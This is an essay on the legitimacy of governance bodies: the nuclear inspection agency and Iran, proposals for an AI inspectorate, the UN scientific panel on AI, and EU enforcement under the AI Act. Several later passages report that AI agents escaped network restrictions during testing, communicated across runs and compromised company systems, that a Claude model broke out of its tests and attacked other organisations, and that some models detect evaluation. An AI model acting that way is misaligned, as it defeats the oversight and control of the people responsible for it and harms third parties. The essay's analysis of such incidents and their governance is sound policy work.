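The last requirement is especially important because most people cannot find out directly whether an agency is effective or honest, but they can tell whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic examine the car. Independent groups act as the mechanics. Each knows some of the facts, and officials behave better because they cannot predict when somebody will combine them.

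It is also not enough for an institution to answer to someone. The World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, and this may have made its faults worse. People must be able to dispute whom an institution should answer to, since nobody yet knows what role such bodies should play in a just world.

An institution need not fully meet the middle three requirements, but the more of them it meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that meets the standard gives people a reason to follow its rules even when they would have written different ones, because it can deliver its benefits only if members treat the rules as binding.

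### What critics object to

In *Assessing the Global Order* (2012), Laura Valentini denies that legitimacy is a separate and weaker value than justice. She thinks both express equal respect for persons. Where people disagree deeply, she argues, equal respect requires protecting basic rights and also democratic participation. Buchanan and Keohane lower the standard for legitimacy because people disagree about justice, but Valentini sees that disagreement as a reason to give people a share in decisions.

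Antoinette Scherz (2021), in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, objects that one standard cannot fit every institution, and that institutions with more power over people should meet stricter conditions. This seems right to me for inspection, because ordering a shutdown exercises much more power than publishing a measurement.

Buchanan and Keohane also do not say how much lost integrity a large benefit can excuse, so a supporter and an opponent of the Agency could use the same list and reach opposite verdicts. The independent groups are unelected too, and many depend on money from rich countries. Buchanan and Keohane partly address this concern by limiting the groups to monitoring and leaving penalties to national legislatures.

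Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", also applies here. Two rival inspectorates could both be useful, honest and open, and a government could not use the standard to decide which to admit. The best reply is that an established institution already has other states' cooperation, and splitting that cooperation between two bodies would lose much of the benefit.

### How the Agency measures up

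The Agency has broad consent from democratic states. Nearly all of them belong to it, and thirteen governments, including Argentina, Canada and Japan, joined the four Western powers in sponsoring the referral of September 2026. But democratic states have not always let inspectors work. The Associated Press reports that inspectors had to cancel a visit to a newly disclosed enrichment plant at Isfahan, scheduled for the day the bombing began in June 2025. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

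A body that measures uranium and has no police can also meet the standard of minimal moral acceptability fairly easily. The main risk is that others will misuse what inspectors learn. Iran has asked the Agency to ensure that nobody discloses or exploits information about its programme. Whatever one thinks of Iran's other conduct, this is a reasonable demand from a country whose nuclear sites have been bombed.

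Iraq and, in a different way, Iran since 2025 are good evidence of comparative benefit. The Agency's guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month. They have not verified Iran's since the strikes, and satellites and spies have not provided a substitute that other governments can check.

The record on integrity is weaker. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western powers, says that the Board had a "mandatory obligation" to report Iran once it had found non-compliance, but let five meetings pass without doing so. The four powers describe this as patience, and giving diplomacy time was sensible. But a duty that the Board can postpone whenever a majority prefers is close to optional. In 2004 the Board had also declined to find South Korea in non-compliance, although the country's scientists had secretly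 enriched uranium. The amounts were very small and South Korea had cooperated, which may justify the difference. But South Korea was also an American ally, and governments that are not may suspect that this influenced the decision.

The Agency's work is more public than its rules require. The Board meets in private and Grossi's quarterly reports are confidential, but journalists usually obtain the reports within hours. In June 2025 the Board also decided to publish its resolution and his reports on the case. Groups such as the Arms Control Association can then debate what the findings mean. They can check the Agency's reasoning better than its measurements, because they cannot visit the sites or test the samples.

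Outsiders have least influence over the Agency's goals. The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, the same five that have permanent seats on the Security Council. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament but, unlike the other members, do not have to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iran joined, and two countries that are not obliged to place all their material under safeguards bombed the sites it had opened to inspectors. *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports Iranian diplomats' complaint that Grossi applies a double standard to such attacks.

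Buchanan and Keohane admit that a ban on violating basic rights does not answer the complaint that powerful countries dominate an institution. They therefore require that people be able to contest and revise the institution's terms. But any amendment to the NPT needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states. This inequality may be tolerable, because a world with many more nuclear powers would probably be worse for the weaker states too. Iran still has a fair complaint about the treaty, but that complaint does not justify hiding uranium from inspectors.

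### An "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. For systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would carry out inspections, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how models were released. This goes further than the IAEA, whose safety standards do not bind the states that run reactors. The next month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

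Later proposals follow the nuclear model to varying degrees. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body did not yet recommend an agency, but accepted that graver risks might require one with powers of verification and enforcement. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, suggested pairing an international research centre with an IAEA-like body that would monitor for unsafe projects. Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and stressed that such a body would have to respond quickly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) instead proposes that an international organisation certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly, much as civil aviation authorities are checked. Other countries could refuse to trade in AI products with those that failed certification.

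Inspectors could measure some things well, because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and as much electricity as a city uses. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) worked out how inspectors might check a developer's account of a training run. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would describe the run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same weights. They would also track who bought the chips, to make sure that none were missing. As under a nuclear safeguards agreement, inspectors would start from a declaration and look for discrepancies.

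An AI inspection modelled on nuclear inspection would show how much computing power a developer had used, which is only a rough guide to danger. The amount of nuclear material is a much better guide. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, hence the estimate of ten bombs. There is no such figure for AI. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power, and they can improve a model after an inspector has left.

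Inspectors would therefore have to test what a model can do and judge what the results mean. A successful test can prove that a model is able to attack a power grid, but a failed one may mean only that the testers did not find the right method. Like Grossi in May 2025, AI inspectors would often be unable to give an assurance but have no evidence of anything worse. Governments should agree beforehand how to respond to such a report. Otherwise, a rival government could treat an inspector's uncertainty as proof and attack a data centre, ending the inspections that might have settled the matter.

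Nuclear technology also has peaceful and military uses, but enrichment levels do much to distinguish them. The reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent caused so much alarm because it was close to the level needed for a weapon and had little civilian purpose. An AI model that finds software flaws has no equivalent level, because engineers can use the same weights to repair flaws that criminals use to exploit them. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector who checks the inventory may find nothing missing.

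Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems, because companies own many nuclear plants and governments oblige them to admit inspectors. In 2004 Brazil wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the Agency agreed on a way to verify the material without seeing all the equipment. AI companies could seek similar protection for their methods. A greater concern is that AI companies understand their technology better than most governments do, so an inspectorate would have to hire many of its experts from the firms it inspected.

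The nuclear analogy is hardest to apply to the question of which states accept inspection. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, two of the five states that the NPT exempts from full safeguards. An AI agency that copied the nuclear system would therefore exempt the states with the most powerful models. To inspect those models, it would need the strongest states to open their laboratories from the start, and the Baruch Plan failed over almost the same demand.

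Outside scrutiny could be easier for AI in one respect, because independent researchers can test a released model themselves but cannot test a uranium stockpile. They would still have no access to unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous, just as inspectors have no access to Iran's bombed plants. An agency that verified only chips and training runs could still tell governments whether a developer had kept to a declared limit. But its inspectors would have no special claim to be believed about whether the limit was low enough, which is a scientific question as well as a political one.

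## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

To decide how low to set a limit on AI, governments need someone to tell them what research has found about the danger. Since early 2026 the United Nations has had a group of scientists for this, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members summarise research and cannot make rules, so they need only epistemic authority. But they choose which dangers to write about, how to describe them and how much evidence to require. Critics think these choices favour some interests over others.

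### How governments set up the Panel

Governments promised to create the Panel in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, when it adopted without a vote the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325. The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Each year it must publish one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add briefs on particular subjects. It could therefore report that a safety test misses half of the dangerous models, but not tell governments to ban models that fail the test. Governments excluded military uses of AI from its work.

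UN Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for members. According to the Inquirer, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres then recommended forty people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the United States and China have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

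This time the Assembly did vote, and the United States objected that the UN was overreaching. Its delegate, Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", fearing that authoritarian governments might influence them. Lovelace also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres saw the Panel as a way to help countries without much technology of their own. Euronews (2026) reported him saying that it would let all member states "engage on an equal footing".

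The American objection confuses the authority to make decisions with authority on facts. Governments keep their power to decide when the Panel publishes a summary of research. The Panel may still gain influence, because laws and treaties tend to start from findings that most governments believe, but the United States can answer a mistaken finding with better evidence. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because officials screened the candidates and the Assembly received a finished list of forty names.

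The members first met in March 2026 and gathered in person in Madrid in April. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after more than sixty online meetings, and plan a full report for 2027.

### Credibility and political legitimacy

Few ministers can check a claim about how an AI model behaves. Like Buchanan and Keohane's used-car buyer, they must rely on indirect signs, such as whether the experts used a sound method, whether anyone could pressure them, and whether they have been right before. The Panel is too new to have a record like the one nuclear inspectors earned in Iraq, so for now its credibility depends on its methods and independence.

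In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Tony Oweke contrasts scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Oweke uses "legitimacy" in its sociological sense, as something governments grant to institutions that they think respond to their priorities and represent countries like theirs. More of one can mean less of the other. Governments that help to write a report may remove whatever embarrasses them, while scientists who write it without talking to governments may answer questions that no minister is asking.

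Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. During the talks on the Panel, this bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to guide its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions are understandable. A country with few AI researchers may have no other way to get its problems onto the agenda, but a government that wanted to suppress a finding could use the same channel.

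The two sides agreed more easily on keeping large technology companies from influencing the Panel and on limiting UN offices to administrative help. Oweke explains that these offices compete for money and responsibilities. Governments did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped to draw on the wider UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat, but with staff from several other UN bodies. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

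Governments have much more control over the older Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line, and *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem".

| | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | The founding resolution does not say |
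| Who chooses the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments set the broad subject, and the Panel chooses topics for its briefs |
| Who approves the text | Scientists write the report, and governments approve the summary line by line | The Panel alone |
| How long an assessment takes | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss a sentence about rising temperatures as the opinion of a few academics, because it has already accepted that sentence in front of all the others. But approval takes a long time, and Oweke reports that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. These problems would be worse for AI. The American and Chinese governments would have a strong interest in softening sentences about their own leading developers. AI also changes too quickly for such a slow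 process. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months, and a report that took seven years would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

The Panel is therefore better off without government approval of its text, but the lack of government approval for its procedures is harder to defend. The IPCC's plenary decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to approve reports, whereas governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and passed what Oweke calls a "vague" resolution. Rules that governments adopt before anyone knows which findings they will affect are hard to use against a particular finding. Such rules would also have given the developing countries some of the influence they wanted without letting anyone edit the Panel's findings.

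Governments still have indirect influence. They appoint the members and provide much of the money, and at a review in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, they may decide whether the Panel continues. Although no official can change what the members write, those who want the Panel to continue have a reason not to offend too many governments.

### Who employs the experts and who pays

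Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. There are good reasons to include such people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector, and that government experts mostly see only the test results developers choose to share. An engineer from one of these firms may know which safety tests work badly in practice, but may also be reluctant to endorse a finding that would cost the firm money.

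As UN experts, all the members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This promise protects against direct orders, but it cannot remove a company employee's loyalty to colleagues, hopes of promotion, or sincere opinions formed over years in the job.

The resolution also requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest and members to keep their disclosures up to date. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the public could not see any individual declarations. The preliminary report names the Panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that donors had captured the Panel, but argued that scientists should not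 ask the public simply to trust them.

Other scientific bodies handle experts' conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and WHO discloses interests before meetings and in reports. IPCC experts disclose theirs confidentially to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing declarations, as the medicines agency does, and having a committee that can exclude members from discussions in which they have a stake. They also disclosed their own interests. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, the site that published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Knowing this helps readers judge their criticism, though it does not refute it.

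In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British outlet Byline Times, made the more serious allegation that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Independent confirmation is hard to find, so the alleged ties should not be treated as established. Even if the UN did acknowledge conflicts, as the headline states, that would not show that any finding was biased, because the resolution assumes that experts may have conflicts and asks them to disclose any. But if the members' declarations were public, anyone could check the allegation against them, and the Panel would not have to rely on people's goodwill.

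Experts can also have an intellectual stake in a finding. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Tucker and colleagues say that the preliminary report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. Few people become leading experts without forming strong views, so a panel cannot avoid this problem by choosing people without opinions, but it can include people who disagree and publish their disagreements.

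### What the Panel found in July

The preliminary report covers much besides catastrophe. The Panel found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested. It also reported that three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters was in the United States, and that AI worked well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Software has translated the word for "smallpox" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "syphilis".

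The Panel is at its best when it explains why studies disagree or why an apparent benefit disappears. In one experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students received different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave only hints did 127 per cent better. On a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those without AI, and the hints reduced this harm. This finding is useful to a minister, who can still decide whether to allow chatbots in schools.

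Other passages come much closer to giving advice. The members wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are a change that "demands action", and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. They called a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it the "most urgent governance shift required". They also suggested that a UN platform was a promising place for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help poorer countries. These may be good ideas, but the platform and the fund would enlarge the role of the UN, which created the Panel.

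People can also easily mistake an option for a recommendation when they describe the Panel's work. The Panel wrote only that financing such as the fund "may help", but *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, calls the fund the Panel's "proposed response". It would be safer to state the goal as a condition. "If governments want independent safety tests, they will need access to the models" lets governments decide whether they want the tests, whereas "governments need access to the models" assumes that they do.

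The members described the report as a broad consensus that no one was expected to endorse in every detail. Readers therefore cannot tell how many members doubted a particular sentence, even though the members say the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement. The report does give a range of views on economic questions. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity run from under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. The members mostly presented a single view on the risk of losing control of AI, where a similar range of opinion would be at least as useful.

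### A definition without developers

Even the Panel's description of AI has drawn criticism. The members wrote that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", that they infer from inputs how to generate outputs, and that modern ones learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this description leaves out the people who design and train the systems.

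Earlier definitions gave people a larger role. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design, and the Panel then left out both design and objectives. Salvaggio argues that calling data "experience" makes a product sound like a creature and draws attention to what the machine can do, away from the people who built it. Governments that borrow the Panel's definition could write the same omission into law.

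The best reply is that a definition only has to pick out a class of things, not say who is responsible for them. A law can define a car without mentioning manufacturers and still make them pay for faulty brakes. The Panel did assign responsibility elsewhere in its report. It called AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and named "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm, a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval. There is also a good reason to avoid "human-defined objectives", because many researchers worry that training can give AI systems goals that nobody chose. A definition that required such objectives would either exclude those systems or wrongly imply that someone had chosen their goals.

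This reply shows that the definition is defensible, but not that it is neutral. Someone who reads about human-defined objectives will ask who defined them, while someone who reads that machines perceive, learn and act is more likely to ask what the machines will do next. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the choice between them depends on which question people most need to ask. The Panel could have prompted both questions, without losing accuracy, by adding that companies and other organisations design and train these systems.

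### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

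The Panel described a version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The members responded partly through their wording, writing that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That is true, but nobody has proved that such violations will end in catastrophe either. By emphasizing the first point, the Panel asked for proof of safety, as regulators do with a new medicine, rather than proof of danger.

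The members were more cautious about employment. They cited a relative fall of about 15 per cent in the employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, compared it with Danish data showing almost no effect, and said they could not yet draw a clear conclusion from the research. It may be right to demand less evidence for a warning about losing control of AI, because a country can help people who lose their jobs but may be unable to reverse a loss of control. This is a good argument, but it depends on a comparison of harms as well as on the data.

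The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. The IPCC partly follows this advice by defining its terms as probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to use similar language, which would be an improvement wherever there is enough evidence to support it.

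Reporting probabilities does not remove the problem entirely because, as Rudner pointed out, a scientist who reports one must still decide that the evidence for it is good enough. The Panel thinks the evidence on the gravest risks is not, and said in a brief published in September that there was no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human extinction. One minister might take this to mean that the risk is negligible and another that it is an emergency. The press release added, correctly, that uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. This counters the first reading, but ministers must still decide how much to spend on a danger of unknown size.

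### Choosing the first subject

In July the Panel had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules among possible subjects for its briefs, but it wrote the first one about a new event. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but makes no recommendations. The Panel released it on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly.

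In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel chose this incident and treated it mainly as a problem with the agents. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a system will take harmful shortcuts if a company gives it a fixed goal, blocks the legitimate ways to reach that goal and barely enforces its own rules. They think the obvious remedy is to hold the company liable. The Panel also discussed liability but noted that courts would struggle to establish what had caused the harm and what counted as reasonable care.

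The criticism is partly unfair. The Panel wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and said in its press release that the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that has acquired a harmful goal. But they suggest different remedies. A government that blames bad security will think of fines and lawsuits, while one that blames the way developers train agents may want to restrict training. The Panel did not recommend restricting training, but it made that response easier to imagine by writing mostly about the agents.

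It also passed over other subjects for now. The preliminary report cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in eleven countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. A follower of Bentham might still begin with loss of control, because even a small chance of a catastrophe for everyone can outweigh a very large present harm. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off might begin with the deepfakes. More research could improve the estimates of both harms, but it could not settle which view of the common good is right.

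So even a body that only reports facts has to judge the common good. This doesn't make its findings less true. The Panel's account of how the agents escaped their restrictions could be accurate even if it should have written about something else first, and a government could accept every detail and still prefer Tucker and colleagues' remedy. But the members' expertise in AI gives no one a special reason to believe them about which harms matter most, and Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to their priorities as much as it would to an order from them.

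The developing countries' wish for a link to governments is more persuasive for the choice of questions than for the text of reports. Governments could propose questions and leave the answers to the scientists. The Panel's co-chairs already meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views, and the members have said they are ready to take on tasks that governments set. The members should also remain free to choose subjects that no government has asked about, since governments have their own reasons for avoiding some questions. Governments had already kept the Panel from studying autonomous weapons by limiting it to civilian AI.

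## The European Commission as regulator of general-purpose AI

The European Commission can make an AI company answer its questions. The United Nations panel could describe how AI agents escaped their restrictions, but it had no such power over the company that built them. The Commission is the European Union's executive, run by commissioners whom voters do not elect. It proposes the Union's laws and enforces some of them itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect a general-purpose AI model, fine the developer and take the model off the European market.

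Defenders of this arrangement argue that the Commission's authority is delegated. Elected politicians passed the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, and gave the Commission the job of applying part of it. On this account, a regulator needs no electorate of its own as long as elected bodies set its task, oversee its work and can take the task away.

### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. Anyone who offers such a model in the Union must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangers, reduce any that are found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

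The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union's market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

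*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. Because high-impact capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Ten thousand chips that each did a million billion of these calculations per second would take about twelve days to reach that threshold.

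A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the developer has to prove this, and the Commission judges the proof. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months, but must offer new reasons. The criteria for designation, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the model's size, its training data, the computing power behind it, and how many businesses and other users it has in the Union.

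Scientists can start the process too. The Commission has recruited sixty independent experts for a scientific panel, separate from the UN's. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to, and must first inform a board of the member states' representatives if it does.

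### What the Commission can order

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and then access to the model. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to ask for source code, weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

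*Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a developer obey the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. These requests are orders in practice, because *Article 101* lets the Commission fine developers that ignore them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million.

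Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers can normally read the unredacted file. The Court of Justice, which ruled for Kadi, can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before any of this happens if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

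These powers do not clearly extend to stopping a training run. A company that lost access to European customers could continue training in Texas. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals.

That exclusion is now at the centre of the Commission's most important AI case. The AI Office prefers to begin with what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", but on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than thirty companies and covered safety and copyright (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). The Commission also questioned OpenAI about the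 attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a Claude model that had broken out of its tests and attacked three other organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far, because both incidents happened during testing. If the experts are right, the agents did their damage before the Commission's mandate began. Only the Union's legislators could close that gap, since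 a delegated regulator has no right to expand its own task because a danger arose earlier than the legislators expected.

### From the ballot to the AI Office

European voters influence the Commission by electing national governments, whose leaders nominate its president and whose ministers sit in the Council of the European Union, and by directly electing the European Parliament every five years. The Parliament and the Council together make most of the Union's laws, within treaties that every member state has ratified.

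| Who holds the post | Who puts them there | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament | Voters in the 27 member states | The same voters |
| Ministers in the Council | National governments | National governments, and indirectly their voters |
| President of the Commission | National leaders nominate, and the Parliament elects | The Parliament, but only together with all the commissioners |
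| Other commissioners | Governments suggest names, the president-elect agrees, and the Parliament approves the whole team | The president, or the Parliament by removing the whole Commission |
| Officials of the AI Office | The Commission hires them | The Commission |

Both elected channels, the European Parliament and the Council, approved the AI Act and its first large amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, the Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. National parliaments had received the draft. The legislators left the main powers over general-purpose models intact, but thought that complying with other parts of the Act had become more burdensome than they expected. They also gave the AI Office wider responsibility for AI systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus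 on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that this includes systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

The Commission is therefore unelected in the sense that voters don't choose it directly. The European Parliament elects its president, and chose Ursula von der Leyen for a second term in July 2024 by 401 votes to 284. German voters don't elect their chancellor directly either, but German parties campaign behind candidates for chancellor. European parties also put forward candidates for Commission president, but European leaders can ignore them, as they did in 2019 when they first nominated von der Leyen.

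Voters also find it hard to dismiss a Commission. Removing one takes two thirds of the votes cast in the Parliament, so a new majority there cannot simply replace it. In July 2025 a motion to remove the Commission failed by 175 votes to 360. The threat of removal can still work. In 1999 a whole Commission resigned over mismanagement before the Parliament could vote. AI Office officials who examine models are several appointments away from any election, as are food inspectors in most democracies.

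### The case for unelected regulators

In the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known defence of non-majoritarian institutions, public bodies with delegated power that legislators keep apart from elections. He argued that politicians who face regular elections are tempted to abandon policies whose benefits come later. For example, a government that has promised stable prices may want low interest rates just before a vote. It can make its promise believable by letting a central bank set the rates.

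Governments face the same temptation over AI. In November 2023, during negotiations over the Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable models. Mistral, a young French company, hoped to catch up with its American competitors. A regulator that answered only to the French government would have found it hard to be strict with Mistral.

Majone defended delegation to regulators only for policies that can leave everyone better off, such as product safety. He thought elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. He also wanted strict procedures to provide some of the accountability that elections do. A regulator should have narrow goals, publish its reasons and face review by the courts.

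This defence applies fairly well to preventing an AI catastrophe, since nearly everyone would benefit. It applies less well to copyright, because strict copyright rules move money from AI companies to authors and publishers. The Commission enforces rules in both areas, though legislators settled the main ones.

The Commission is also much more political than Majone's ideal regulator. It promotes Europe's AI industry, and its trade negotiations with the United States give it reasons unrelated to safety to be lenient with an American developer. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic herself at a summit in Dublin. Majone worried that closer ties to the Parliament would make the Commission more partisan and so less credible as a regulator. Those ties make it easier to call the Commission democratic, but they also weaken his main argument for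 trusting it.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that delegation also works only if a legislature or electorate can monitor the body, assess its performance and revoke its powers. The Parliament can revoke the AI Office's powers by changing the law, but only if the Commission proposes the change and the Council agrees. Monitoring is harder, because much of what the AI Office learns is a trade secret, and the office may struggle to keep up with the companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the planned staff too small and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

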